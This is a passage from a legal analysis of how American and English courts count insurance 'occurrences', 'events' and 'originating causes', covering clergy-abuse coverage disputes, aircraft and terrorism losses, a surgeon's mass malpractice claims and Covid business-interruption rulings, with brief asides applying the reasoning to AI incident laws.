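Those who treat the institution's failure as a single incident can reply that its negligence still counts despite the abuser's act, because preventing that act was the institution's job. Church Law & Tax's *Recent Developments by a Federal Appeals Court Regarding Insurance* describes a dispute over a clinic whose physician had abused patients. The insurer argued that the abuse was intentional and so could not be an insured accident. The court answered that "the immediate cause of the victims' injuries is not the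 only cause", and a federal appeals court later adopted that reasoning for a diocese. Counting the abuser's acts would also make the amount of coverage depend on conduct that the insurance does not cover.

This is a good reply on whether the institution has any insurance, the issue in the clinic case, but it does less to settle the number of occurrences. Poor supervision can be a necessary cause of every injury and still consist of many separate lapses, and step 3 rests on the unsupported assumption that it does not. The argument also has no obvious limit, since an institution that supervises nobody could describe any amount of abuse by any number of employees as one failure.

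### Counting ignored warnings

In the Providence case, the appeals court reversed a ruling that negligent supervision is one occurrence, though lawyers sometimes associate the case with that rule. A priest had abused one boy in two places during two policy years. The diocese bore the first $100,000 of each occurrence, and the share paid by its primary insurers, Lloyd's of London and Centennial, also depended on the number of occurrences. The diocese and its primary insurers wanted the abuse counted as one occurrence, while the excess insurer, Interstate, wanted it counted as more than one.

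The policy's version of the "continuous or repeated exposure" sentence treated exposure as one occurrence only if it was to conditions "existing at or emanating from one location". It also required the injury to happen during the policy period. Lloyd's compared the priest to oil seeping from under a church, which would be one occurrence no matter how long the neighbors lived beside it.

Easterbrook (1996), in *Lee v. Interstate Fire & Casualty Company*, thought the wording was made for asbestos fibers or lead paint and poorly suited to a person who chooses to commit crimes. He also found Lloyd's argument inconsistent. Its lawyer had conceded that if the priest had abused two boys in one year, there would have been two occurrences. But if occurrences are counted by the failure to supervise, the number of boys should make no difference, because the supervision would have been just as negligent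 and just as continuous with two victims as with one.

He proposed looking at what the diocese had done. Negligent hiring happens once per employee, but an employer can revisit a decision not to supervise. If a diocese ignores several warnings, each failure to act can be a separate occurrence, because acting on any of the warnings would have prevented some of the harm. If it received no warnings, or acted on them inadequately, its negligence looks more like a single occurrence. He compared repeatedly ignored warnings to a surgeon who injures a patient and then botches the repair. Those are two occurrences, even though the surgeon and patient are the same.

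That rule concerns one victim. Easterbrook accepted that a single negligent act can produce several occurrences if it causes independent injuries, and gave the example of a drug company whose one bad batch harms many users. That view is hard to reconcile with *Michigan Chemical*, where the judges counted occurrences by mistaken shipment rather than by the number of farmers harmed.

The court never found out how many warnings there had been in Providence, because both sides had asked for a ruling on the policy wording alone and neither had offered evidence about the supervision. Lloyd's had the burden of proof, so it lost. The settlement shares stayed as the parties had first arranged them, on the assumption of two occurrences.

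Of the possible answers, counting warnings fits steps 1 and 2 of the argument best, because it depends on the institution's own conduct. It is hard to apply, though, because institutions settle most of these claims without anyone establishing who knew what and when. Warnings can also reduce the count to zero, because liability policies usually exclude injuries that the policyholder expected. The Fifth Circuit cited a 1996 ruling that a Minnesota diocese had expected the abuse by one of its priests, so there was no occurrence. A diocese might therefore have fewer occurrences after ignoring ten warnings than after ignoring one.

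### One occurrence per child per policy period

In the Louisiana case that Reavley decided, two priests had abused 31 children between August 1976 and June 1983. The Diocese of Lafayette had bought insurance from several companies over those years, and from July 1981 it paid the first $100,000 of each occurrence. The Lloyd's policy had the same definition of "occurrence" as in Providence.

The trial judge counted 31 occurrences, one per child, and assigned all of each child's damages to the company that insured the diocese when the abuse of that child began. The appeals court instead counted one occurrence per child per policy period, so a child abused in three successive periods had suffered three occurrences, however many acts took place in each.

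Reavley took the division by child from a Louisiana decision about a drainage canal whose construction damaged many properties. The state's highest court had counted occurrences from the owners' point of view, so each owner's damage was one occurrence, however many construction activities contributed to it. He took the division by time from Louisiana asbestos cases, in which each year of breathing in fibers could trigger that year's policy. He also objected that the trial judge's approach would leave a child with no cover if the abuse began the day before the diocese bought insurance. He wrote that a later act of abuse was "a new injury", not just a consequence of the first.

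This answer is easy to apply, because a court needs only the number of victims, the dates of the abuse and the policy dates. But it makes the number of occurrences depend on how long each policy runs. One of the Lafayette insurers had sold a three-year policy with a limit of $500,000 per occurrence. Abuse of one child throughout those three years counted as one occurrence, so up to $500,000 was available. Under three one-year policies with the same limit, it would have counted as three occurrences, with up to $1.5 million available. Reavley accepted this difference because the diocese had bought less cover.

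The rule treats abuse of different victims separately even when the incidents are close together in time. In *H.E. Butt Grocery* (1998), a grocery company's employee had abused two children in the same store, a week apart. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the company's insurer, counting the abuse as two occurrences. The company had to pay the first $1 million of each occurrence, so the ruling doubled the amount it might have to pay before its insurance covered the rest.

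In the Duluth case, the diocese wanted more occurrences, presumably because each one had its own coverage limit. The judge granted its request to count by victim, by priest and by policy period. One of the insurers, Catholic Mutual, agreed with that count but not with the diocese's reasons. Easterbrook, like Newman in *Champion*, had warned that the parties would switch sides in this way.

### Separate incidents in New York

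In 2007, the Diocese of Brooklyn settled a claim that a priest had repeatedly abused one child between 1996 and 2002. It paid $2 million plus other consideration that the sources do not specify. The abuse spanned seven annual policy periods. The diocese wanted to recover the whole sum from two of National Union's policies and pay one retention of $250,000. National Union wanted the settlement divided among all seven periods, with a separate retention for each.

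New York's highest court ruled for National Union in 2013, but its judges disagreed about the reasons. Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for three of them, applied the unfortunate-event test and concluded that the incidents were multiple occurrences because they happened over six years and in several places. She also followed Easterbrook in declining to treat a priest as a "condition".

In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. National Union Fire Insurance*, the other two judges who voted on the question thought there was one occurrence. Six years earlier, Graffeo had written the General Electric decision, which counted asbestos claimants separately. She thought this case was very different because it involved one child, one priest and mostly one building, with no long breaks in the abuse. She argued that, from the diocese's point of view, the relevant event was the child's repeated exposure to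 a priest it had negligently hired and supervised.

Graffeo also explained why other courts had divided such cases by year. In *Archdiocese of Portland*, a federal appeals court had counted four occurrences for one child abused over four policy periods, but that policy defined an occurrence by injury "during the policy period", words that National Union's definition lacked. She added that Rivera's group was inconsistent, because it treated the abuse as one continuous harm when dividing the settlement across seven years but as unconnected incidents when counting occurrences. This criticism is strong, and another judge, Robert Smith, also made it.

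Smith nevertheless thought that a single occurrence could require a new retention in every policy year. In an example that MLN Appeals (2013) quotes, he imagined twenty acts against one victim over five years, with five one-year policies. If each retention were $250,000, the institution would pay up to $5 million under Rivera's reasoning (twenty retentions), $250,000 under Graffeo's (one) and $1.25 million under Smith's (five).

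Dividing the actual settlement equally puts about $286,000 in each of the seven periods. Suppose only the two policies the diocese relied on covered the abuse, as the diocese indicated might be the case.

| How the retention applies | National Union pays |
|---|---|
| Once in total (Graffeo) | About $321,000 |
| Once per policy period (Smith) | About $71,000 |
| Once per incident, with at least two incidents in each period (Rivera's reasoning) | Nothing |

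Rivera's reasoning on the number of occurrences had only three of the four votes needed for a precedent, according to MLN Appeals. In *National Union Fire Ins. Co. v Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn*, a New York trial judge still relied on it as the higher court's holding (Kern, 2017). One foster parent had allegedly abused ten foster children over 22 years, and the insurers had paid more than $24 million to defend and settle the lawsuit. The diocese, whose affiliated agencies had placed most of the children, argued that it owed a single retention. Kern required a separate $250,000 retention for each child in each policy period.

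Eight of the children each received $2 million. Each child's time in the foster parent's care overlapped with 13 to 22 policy periods, so dividing each payment evenly across those periods gives at most about $154,000 per period, and the retention would absorb all of it.

Kern distinguished a 2014 decision in which children from two families, who had lived in the same apartment one after the other, were exposed to lead paint there. New York's highest court had allowed only one policy limit for both families, because the landlord's policy treated all injury from the same general conditions as "one accidental loss". Under that wording, injuries to people who had never lived there together could count as one loss if they resulted from the landlord's continuing failure to deal with a hazard.

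### Claims under revival laws

New York's Child Victims Act of 2019 and a similar California law let people sue over past abuse even though the time limit had expired. In September 2025 a New York judge held that London insurers owed the Archdiocese of New York up to $200,000 per occurrence, without subtracting its $100,000 retention from that limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Archdiocese Beats London Insurers on Sex Abuse Claims* (2025). If 100 victims had large claims in one policy period, treating each victim as a separate occurrence would make up to $20 million available, before any overall cap, while treating a single failure of supervision as the occurrence would make $200,000 available.

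An annual cap can shrink that difference, because once claims reach the cap, finding more occurrences does not increase the payout. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Get Mixed Ruling on California Diocese Sex Abuse Claims* (2025) describes a dispute between insurers and the Diocese of Orange, which faces more than 200 revived lawsuits. A federal judge in California found that one insurer's policies paid at most $5 million a year for all general liability claims.

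Other institutions have sought coverage under policies that began after the abuse ended. In a case against Darlington School, a Georgia boarding school, a trial judge ruled that victims' continuing mental anguish was a covered injury under policies mainly in effect from 1996 to 2000, according to Simpson Thacher's *Georgia Appeals Court Vacates $354 Million Judgment Against Insurers* (2026). The appeals court reversed the resulting $345 million judgment on March 6, 2026, holding that continuing anguish does not arise anew in each later policy period (Claims Journal's *Georgia Appeals Court Reverses $345M Judgment Against Insurers in School Sex Abuse* (2026)). Reavley had made the same distinction between a new act and the lasting effects of an old one.

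The largest New York dispute is over whether there were any occurrences at all. *Rival Websites Fuel NY Archdiocese-Chubb Feud Over Abuse Payouts* reports that most of the revived lawsuits against the Archdiocese of New York accuse it of failing to vet or supervise abusers. Its insurer, Chubb, replies that the archdiocese knew about widespread abuse for nearly a century and put its reputation first, so the injuries were not accidental and there were no occurrences to insure. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that a trial judge rejected Chubb's case in 2023, but an appeals court revived it the following April. If Chubb proves its account, it will have shown something close to a single institution-wide cause, and it will not have to cover the resulting injuries.

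## Event, originating cause and related series in English law

English judges start with the contract's aggregating words and ask what those words require the losses to have in common. "Event" and "occurrence" are narrow, "originating cause" is wide, and "related series" can be either, depending on the rest of the clause.

Two recent Court of Appeal rulings had opposite results, largely because the insurance policies were worded differently. In August 2021 the court refused to add together the claims of clients whose solicitor had stolen from them over 12 years. Five months later it added together the claims of about 750 patients whom one surgeon had mistreated over 14 years. Both men had acted dishonestly, but the solicitor's firm's policy required a related series of acts, while the policy of the surgeon's private hospitals required only "one source or original cause".

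English judges usually do not read these clauses against the insurer, although American judges often do. In the UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), Lord Toulson explained that adding claims together can help either side, so a court should not start with a preference for a broad or a narrow reading.

### What happened and why it happened

The standard definitions come from Lord Mustill's speech in *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (House of Lords, 1996). He said an event happens at a particular time and place and "in a particular way". He called a cause "less constricted" because it can be "a continuing state of affairs" or even "the absence of something happening". He thought the word "originating" allowed the widest possible search for something that unified the losses. Lady Justice Andrews quoted him in the surgeon's case, *Spire Healthcare Limited v Royal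 & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2022), and added another judge's shorter version, that "event" describes what has happened and "cause" describes why.

An earlier case involved a Lloyd's underwriter named Outhwaite, who wrote 32 contracts reinsuring other companies' old policies without investigating how much asbestos disease might cost. The investors in his syndicates lost heavily and sued the company that managed the syndicates. The company's liability insurer paid and then claimed from a reinsurer, under a contract that allowed losses to be added together only if they arose "out of one event". Arbitrators decided that Outhwaite's failure to do the research was one event, and a judge upheld their decision.

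The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1995. According to the case summary *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp*, the judges contrasted a historical event such as the Hundred Years' War with a single event such as a particular hurricane. Outhwaite's "sustained state of ignorance" was not a single event because it had no date, place or manner. Each contract had all three, but there were 32 of them, so together they were not a single event either.

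*Axa* concerned three underwriters at the Gooda Walker group, who had taken part in what the London market called the LMX spiral. Reinsurers had reinsured one another so heavily that a single catastrophe loss could come back to the same companies repeatedly. Investors who lost money sued, and a dispute followed over a liability policy that added together claims from "one originating cause". Justice Phillips found three originating causes, one for each underwriter, because each had misjudged the spiral independently, though in the same way.

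Axa's reinsurance contract used the word "event" instead. Two lower courts thought the losses should be grouped in the same way under both contracts. The House of Lords disagreed, because a reinsurer that covers one layer of an insurer's whole account has not necessarily agreed to the insurer's way of counting. One underwriter's continuing misjudgment could therefore be an originating cause under the insurance without being an event under the reinsurance. An insurer may then have to treat many claims as one loss when it pays its customer but as separate losses when it claims from its reinsurer.

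### The four unities

Losses rarely happen at exactly the same time and place, so courts need a way to decide how close they must be to count as one event. English courts use a method from a 1972 arbitration about hijacked airliners.

On September 6, 1970, members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked three aircraft. They took one to Cairo and blew it up soon after it landed. They took the other two to Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan. On September 9, they hijacked a fourth and took it there too. They threatened to destroy the aircraft unless several governments released prisoners. On September 12, after negotiations made no progress, they blew up the three aircraft at Dawson's Field, almost certainly within ten minutes of each other.

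In the *Dawson's Field and Cairo* arbitration, the arbitrator, Kerr, added together the losses of the three aircraft at the airstrip but not the loss of the one in Cairo. He imagined an informed observer watching the explosions and asked how far the losses were united in cause, place, time and the purposes of the people responsible. Lawyers now call these factors the unities.

The reinsurers argued that the aircraft were already lost when the PFLP hijacked them. If Kerr had agreed, he would have counted every aircraft separately, because different people seized them in places far apart. He decided that the aircraft at the airstrip were not lost until they exploded, since the hijackers might still have released them. The number of events therefore depended on when an aircraft legally counts as lost, which has little to do with how closely the hijackers worked together.

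Kerr also refused to treat the PFLP's overall plan as the event that linked the losses, writing that "a plan cannot by itself constitute an event". But he accepted that carrying out one decision to destroy three aircraft together was an event, because an observer could see it happen.

Justice Rix used the same approach in *Kuwait Airways v Kuwait Insurance* (1996). Iraqi forces captured Kuwait's airport and 15 of the airline's aircraft on August 2, 1990. They flew 14 of the aircraft to Iraq by August 8 and the last one later, after making it airworthy. Rix held that the airline had lost all 15 on the day of the capture. He found one occurrence because the losses shared a time, place, cause and intention. Because the policy covered war risks, he thought it fair to describe the occurrence broadly. He added that the imaginary observer stands in the policyholder's position and that a court must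 use the true facts, even if nobody knew them at the time.

In a later test case, *Scott v Copenhagen Re*, the loss of a British Airways jet at the same airport counted as a separate event. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Single or aggregating event* reports that this loss differed from the Kuwaiti losses on three of the four unities. Iraq had taken the Kuwaiti fleet for economic reasons, whereas the British Airways jet was lost months later, in retaliation for the outbreak of war. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2003, although some reinsurers had already claimed for the Kuwaiti and British losses as a single loss and been paid, according to Mondaq's *Back to the future*.

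Rix, by then an appeal judge, wrote in *Scott* that counting events remains "an exercise of judgment". The unities help a court think about the question but do not replace the words of the contract. Devereux Chambers' *Watch your Words* explains that the court also required a significant causal link for losses to "arise from" an event. California courts require a much weaker causal link when they interpret similar words in an insurance policy.

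The riots in Indonesia before President Suharto resigned raised the question of whether coordinated attacks in many places count as one occurrence. On May 14 and 15, 1998, rioters damaged at least 21 stores belonging to one retailer. Lexington, which had agreed to pay up to $5 million "per occurrence", wanted to count all the damage as one occurrence. It alleged that members of the government had instigated the riots, partly to justify stricter law enforcement.

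The Court of Appeal decided *Mann & Anor v Lexington Insurance Company* (2000) before any trial had established whether the riots were centrally orchestrated. The judges ruled that it would make no difference. According to Devereux Chambers, orchestration was the only link between damage at different locations over two days, and it was not enough to make the losses count as one. A lawyer for the winning side told Insurance Times that each store was a separate loss whether or not the riots had a common cause.

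### September 11 as two events

In *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (2013), Justice Field in the High Court upheld arbitrators' finding that the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were two events, rejecting Aioi's argument that they were one. The losses came from claims against the airlines and the security companies that had screened the passengers. Those companies' insurers passed part of the cost to reinsurers, which passed part of it on to Aioi. Aioi's four contracts covered between $1 million and $3 million for each loss above $100,000, and treated a series of occurrences "arising out of one event" as one loss.

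The arbitrators considered each of the unities in turn.

| Unity | What linked the two attacks | Why the arbitrators still found two events |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | One al-Qaeda plot | A plot is not itself an event |
| Cause | Similar methods | Two hijackings of two aircraft caused separate losses |
| Time | Flights and crashes close together on one morning | Deaths and injuries began and ended at different times for each flight and its tower |
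| Place | Two towers in one complex | The towers were separate buildings that "did not stand or fall together" |

They measured time from passenger check-in to the collapse of the towers because the claims were against airlines and security companies. A different security company had screened the passengers on each flight, so the two hijackings were less alike from the policyholders' position than they appeared to onlookers.

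The arbitrators then checked their answer against the other two flights hijacked that morning. Nobody had suggested that all four hijackings were one event, so it would have been strange to join only the two in New York. They wrote that an observer near the towers "would clearly have in his mind two incidents". The AI laws also use the word "incident", but the arbitrators used it in passing and were not interpreting a statute.

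The ruling is weaker authority for finding two events than it may seem, because Field was looking for errors of law and held only that the panel's decision "was one which was open to them". Another panel might have been entitled to find one event.

His reasoning about time is also hard to accept. He wrote that when the second aircraft struck was unrelated to when the first did, but the hijackers had planned to seize all four flights within minutes of one another. The arbitrators made a better point about cause, which was that each hijacking could succeed or fail without the others. Silverstein also argued this in New York.

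The arbitrators saw no conflict with the American ruling that counted one occurrence under the WilProp form. They considered the form's wording, "one series of similar causes", much wider than "one event" and closer to an originating cause.

### When acts form a related series

In the 1990s, British banks and advisers sold private pensions to many people who would have done better to stay in their employers' schemes. Insurance Post's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure* reports that Lloyds TSB's companies faced around 22,000 claims, worth about £100 million. Their insurance had a £1 million deductible, which no single claim could reach, so they could recover only if the claims resulted from a "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)", as the policy wording quoted in Mondaq's *Aggregation of losses* required.

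The bank argued that its failure to train and monitor its sales staff was the single omission behind all the claims, but the House of Lords rejected this in 2003. The policy defined an "act or omission" as the breach that made the bank liable, and each customer's claim came from the bad advice given to that customer. The case summary *Lloyds TSB General Insurance Holdings and others v Lloyds Bank Group* calls the lack of training "legally irrelevant" to that liability.

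The bank argued in the alternative that thousands of similar sales with a common origin were a related series. Lord Hoffmann answered that acts form such a series only if together they resulted in each of the claims. Otherwise, he reasoned, the few words in parentheses would undo the narrow wording before them. Lord Hobhouse accepted a somewhat broader reading, which would include a firm's sales of a pension scheme to one person after another using the same misleading document. The other three judges did not choose between the two readings.

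The 2021 solicitor case shows how demanding Hoffmann's test is. Linda Box, the senior partner of a Yorkshire law firm, had run a multimillion-pound fraud on its clients. According to Legal Futures' *CA rejects insurer's aggregation bid in huge law firm fraud*, the firm's insurer had already paid £2 million. It wanted to pay no more and argued that Box's dishonesty made all the thefts a series of related acts.

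The Court of Appeal, as quoted by Hailsham Chambers, said that if three acts each lead to a different client's claim, the claims stay separate, even if the acts are related. The claims can be added together only if each one results from all three acts. When Box stole from one client and later from another, neither client's loss depended on both thefts. ICLR's *Bishop of Leeds v Dixon Coles & Gill* records that the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in May 2022.

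### When transactions form a related series

After the Lloyds TSB decision, insurers pressed for wording in solicitors' policies that would let them combine more claims. In 2005 the Law Society, which set the minimum terms for that insurance, allowed them to combine claims from similar acts "in a series of related matters or transactions".

The UK Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Woodman*. A group of companies had raised money from private investors for two holiday resorts, one near Izmir in Turkey and one in Marrakech. Solicitors held the money and were supposed to release it only once the investors had enough security over land or other assets. The investors alleged that the solicitors released it too early. The developers collapsed, and 214 investors claimed more than £10 million.

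The solicitors' insurance paid up to £3 million per claim. If all the investors' claims counted as one, the insurer would pay at most £3 million. If there was one claim per resort, it would pay at most £6 million. If each investor had a separate claim, the limit would probably not reduce what the insurer paid.

Each court that heard the case read "related" differently. The trial judge required the transactions to depend on one another. No investor's contract depended on another's, so he kept all the claims separate. The Court of Appeal instead required an "intrinsic" relationship between the transactions. Toulson found that word unclear and pointed out that it might exclude even Hobhouse's example, because the only connection between the buyers of the pension scheme was the firm that sold it to them.

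His own test was whether the transactions "in some way fit together", judged objectively and not from the solicitors' or the investors' side alone. The transactions of investors in the same resort met this test because their money was meant to fund one project and a shared trust protected it. Toulson did not think the transactions of the two groups of investors fitted together. Both groups had dealt with the same group of developers and the same solicitors under nearly the same legal structure. He called this similarity "striking" but said it was not enough, as the land, the trusts and the assets were different.

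This test is easier to meet than Hoffmann's because it does not require one investor's loss to result from what the solicitors did with another's money. It is also less predictable. Toulson called its application "acutely fact sensitive" and left the parties free to argue that further evidence changed the result.

### How far back an originating cause can go

Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, operated at two private hospitals run by Spire Healthcare. In some patients who needed a mastectomy, he left breast tissue behind, which exposed them to a risk that the cancer would return. He falsely told others that their tests showed cancer or a risk of it, then performed operations they did not need, apparently for the fees. He is serving a 20-year prison sentence.

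Spire spent a little over £37 million on compensation and legal costs. Its insurance covered up to £10 million for all claims from "one source or original cause" and £20 million overall. The trial judge found two causes, one for each group of patients, so the insurer owed £20 million. The Court of Appeal found only one cause, which reduced the amount to £10 million.

Andrews held that the trial judge was wrong to look for differences between the patients rather than for something their claims had in common. Any one of four common factors was enough: Paterson himself, his dishonesty, his practice of operating without informed consent, or his disregard for his patients' welfare. Paterson's reasons for mistreating each group did not matter.

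Spire was liable for its own failings, such as poor investigation by its managers, and the policy did not insure the surgeon. In American abuse cases, similar arrangements led to arguments about whether to count the institution's negligence or the abuser's acts. Andrews could avoid that choice because an "original cause" does not have to be the immediate or only cause of the loss. She could trace the claims past the hospitals' failings to the surgeon they had failed to stop.

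Losses inflicted by unconnected wrongdoers can also share an originating cause. Over 18 months, a succession of people, probably acting independently, stole or vandalized equipment at the Port of Sunderland. The Court of Appeal held in 1998 that the losses had one original cause, the port's inadequate system for protecting the goods. CMS's *Reinsurance* notes that if the contract had used the words "any one event", the reinsurers could have treated each theft or act of vandalism separately.

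Poor training can also be an originating cause. In *Countrywide v Marshall* (2002), a judge accepted, on assumed facts, that it was the factor behind a whole group of claims. The House of Lords rejected much the same argument from Lloyds TSB a year later, because that policy grouped claims by act or omission rather than by originating cause.

Even under this wording, Andrews wrote, there must be some causal link, and a court should not go back to "remote or coincidental causes" that do not meaningfully explain what happened. Under Justice Phillips's decision on the Gooda Walker underwriters, people who separately make the same mistake are separate causes. Devereux Chambers suggests that the answer could change if the underwriters had reached their shared misunderstanding in a joint discussion. The port's thieves also acted separately, but one inadequate security system allowed all the losses.

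English law is less clear about how general a description of a cause can be. In a 2018 case, insurers tried to combine claims against an architect for unsafe structural engineering with claims for details missing from the designs. The judge thought "poor initial design" was too vague to be an original cause of both. Yet Andrews said an orthopedic surgeon who misdiagnoses one patient, botches another's operation and gives a third the wrong aftercare instructions would be a single cause of all three claims. She called the architect ruling understandable on its facts and denied that it set a wider principle. That does not explain why incompetence can be the single cause of a surgeon's different mistakes but not of an architect's.

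### The wordings compared

"Related series" needs two rows, because the courts have read it more strictly for acts than for transactions.

| Aggregating words | What must link the losses | Case that passes | Case that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One happening, judged by time, place, cause and intention; a shared plan is not enough | Iraq's capture of 15 aircraft at Kuwait's airport | An underwriter's 32 contracts, all written in ignorance of asbestos risks |
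| Originating cause | A common explanation, which can be a lasting state of affairs but not a remote or very vague one | About 750 patients of one dishonest surgeon | Three underwriters who separately made the same mistake |
| Related series of acts | All the acts together must cause each claim | Hypothetical: two thefts that combine to cause each client's loss | One solicitor's thefts from different clients |
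| Series of related transactions | The transactions must fit together; similarity is not enough | Investors in one resort who shared a trust | Investors in two similar resorts |

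## Pandemic losses and cyber catastrophes

The English tests for an event assume that something happened in a particular place, such as the explosions at Dawson's Field, but Covid-19 spread for months and in every town. When British businesses claimed for lost income, the courts counted each infected person separately in one case and each government order in another, and in a third they treated the whole outbreak as one catastrophe. It is equally unclear where a computer failure that spreads from company to company begins and ends, and some insurers try to set out in writing how to count such losses before any happen.

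### How one infection can help cause a lockdown

Many British businesses had insurance for income lost after a serious infectious disease occurred within 25 miles of their premises. In March 2020 the government closed businesses across the country. Insurers argued that it would have done so even if nobody within 25 miles of a given shop had fallen ill, so the local cases had made no difference. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers, brought a test case, which the UK Supreme Court decided in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021).

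On the counting question, Lords Hamblen and Leggatt, writing for the majority, agreed with the insurers. They applied Lord Mustill's definition of an event and held that each person's illness was a separate "occurrence". The regulator had argued that the whole outbreak was one. If one visitor infected a whole household on one day, that might arguably be one occurrence, but infections on different days, in different towns and from different sources could not be.

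This seemed bad for policyholders, because it left only the local cases insured. But the judges then rejected the insurers' test of causation, under which an event causes a loss only if the loss would not have happened "but for" that event. They gave the example of 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The bus would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, and none of them could have moved it alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall.

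They reasoned about infections in the same way. The government had acted because of all the cases in the country, so each case that had occurred by the date of a measure was a separate and equally effective cause of it. A business needed to show only one case within 25 miles of it.

One insurer proposed weighing the local cases against all the others, which would have defeated nearly every claim. The judges answered that nobody could divide the effect of a national closure between different groups of infections.

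The judges said that whether a small contribution to a loss counts as a cause depends on the context, and that in insurance what matters is the risk the insurer agreed to cover. Insurers who cover infectious disease know that an outbreak will not stay within a 25-mile radius. Two other judges agreed with the result but were less sure about counting occurrences by patient. Lord Briggs pointed out that people call a hurricane or a flood an occurrence even though it lasts for some time and moves, and he thought the word could fit a pandemic too.

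*Arch* explains how a single indivisible loss can have many causes. The forty AI-enabled attacks pose the opposite problem, because each attack causes its own two deaths and the difficulty is finding something that links them.

### The virus, the government's orders or the pubs

The *Arch* ruling decided whether insurers had to pay, but not how many times. In 2022, the same judge heard three cases on that question, one after another. The claimants were the bakery chain Greggs, the restaurant company Various Eateries, and Stonegate, which ran about 760 pubs and other venues. All three had bought insurance on the same broker's form, which treated losses as a single loss if they "arise from, are attributable to or are in connection with a single occurrence".

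Stonegate's policy paid up to £2.5 million for each loss from disease. Its insurers said they owed one payment of that size, according to The Caterer's *Stonegate to appeal aspects of business interruption insurance ruling*. S&P Global (2022) reported that Stonegate wanted £1.1 billion and argued that the limit applied to each of its premises. Greggs claimed more than £150 million and Various Eateries more than £16.3 million. At £2.5 million per occurrence, Stonegate needed at least 440 occurrences to recover its full claim, and Various Eateries needed at least seven.

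The insurers pleaded 19 versions of the single occurrence against Stonegate. In *Stonegate Pub Company Limited v MS Amlin Corporate Member Limited*, Butcher (2022) first considered the one they preferred, which used *Arch* against the policyholders. The insurers argued that if every infection was an effective cause of all the losses, then all the losses were connected with any one infection, which is plainly a single occurrence. On this argument, Stonegate would get £2.5 million.

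Butcher thought this had "an initial plausibility" but rejected it. The pubs had closed only because there were so many infections, and nobody looking for the single occurrence behind the losses would pick one patient's infection. He held that the clause required a particular, identifiable occurrence that made it sensible to treat the losses as one. A cause no more important than thousands of others does not meet that requirement, even if it is a cause in law.

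The insurers also relied on the beginning of the pandemic. Scientific evidence pointed to at least two and possibly as many as 15 successful jumps of the virus from animals to people, most likely at a market in Wuhan in late 2019. Butcher was willing to call these first infections one occurrence because they were close together in time and place, but he did not extend this to the disease's later spread through Wuhan. It helped the insurers that he took the viewpoint of an informed person in Stonegate's position in the spring of 2020, since a few infections at one market look like one event from that distance.

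He also had to decide what that observer knew. Stonegate's insurers relied on Rix's rule in the Kuwait Airways case about true facts, and read it to include anything that later investigation might uncover, even if that took ten years. Butcher objected that this kind of insurance exists to keep a company going while it is losing money, so someone has to be able to count the occurrences soon after the losses start. Except in cases such as fraud, he limited the observer to what a reasonable policyholder would have known in March or April 2020. AI developers have only days to report a critical safety incident, so they have a similar reason to want a count that does not depend on years of research.

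The Wuhan infections still did not determine the number of payments. In the Various Eateries case, Butcher found them too remote from the closure of British restaurants, according to the *Summary note of the Court of Appeal judgment* (2024) by 2TG, the chambers of the barristers who acted for the insurer, Allianz. He also rejected the virus's arrival in Britain, because it had arrived many times. He chose the government's measures, because each had a date and an author and directly affected the restaurants. But he refused to find a new occurrence every time ministers reviewed or relaxed a measure, though doing so would have given Various Eateries more policy limits.

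Butcher also rejected the argument that each pub had suffered a separate loss. For some other dangers, Stonegate's policy set a limit of nearly £2.5 billion per loss, the declared value of the entire business. That limit would make no sense if a single loss could affect only one pub. Another clause referred to a loss "affecting one or more Insured Locations". Butcher added that Stonegate was the only company insured. If separately insured companies had owned the pubs, each would in effect have had its own insurance, so the maximum payment could depend on how a group arranged its ownership.

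| Proposed unit | Was it an occurrence? | Did it set the count? | Most that Stonegate could have recovered for disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human infections in Wuhan | Yes | No, too remote | £2.5 million |
| Arrival of the virus in Britain | The judges disagreed | No, too remote | £2.5 million |
| Any one infection in Britain | Not in the sense the clause required | No, none stood out | £2.5 million |
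| Each government measure | Yes | Yes | £2.5 million per measure |
| Each premises | No | No, one loss could affect many premises | £1.9 billion |

New Law Journal's *Landmark COVID-19 business interruption case* (2022) reported that the three chains had won, but The Caterer reported that one of Stonegate's insurers also welcomed the ruling, because the judge expected only a small number of losses. If there were five measures, Stonegate could recover at most £12.5 million before deductibles, about 1% of its claim, while Various Eateries could recover up to the same amount, about three-quarters of what it sought.

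The dates of the policies mattered too. In *Greggs PLC v Zurich Insurance PLC* (High Court, 2022), Greggs's policy ran to the end of 2020, so it was still in force when England locked down again that November. Stonegate's policy had ended in April and Various Eateries' in September.

Greggs and Stonegate settled before their appeals were heard. In the remaining case, Allianz appealed to get fewer occurrences and Various Eateries to get more, and both lost in January 2024. Unlike Butcher, Lord Justice Males would have called the virus's arrival in Britain a single occurrence, but he agreed that it was too remote. 2TG summarizes his approach as looking for an event that meaningfully explains the loss. He accepted that this is partly intuitive, and said an appeal court should step in only if the trial judge was plainly wrong. An appeal court could therefore uphold two judges who divided the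 same pandemic into different occurrences.

Butcher held that "in connection with", the linking phrase in these policies, required only a weak and possibly indirect causal link, and that the losses lacked even that link to the first infections in Wuhan. The AI laws use the narrower phrase "arising from". Anyone treating a model's release as the single incident behind all the harms people later caused with it would have to explain why the release was less remote from those harms than the first infections were from the insured losses.

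### One catastrophe for the reinsurer

A different contract word, "catastrophe", allowed an insurer to treat the outbreak as a whole. Covéa had insured many children's nurseries, which the government forced to close on March 20, 2020, and which stayed closed until July. Covéa paid their claims and then claimed from its reinsurer, UnipolSai. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) explains that the dispute went to arbitration and then, unusually for a reinsurance case, to the Court of Appeal. The reinsurance contract used the word "catastrophe" to define which losses could be added together, so the judges had to decide whether the outbreak was one.

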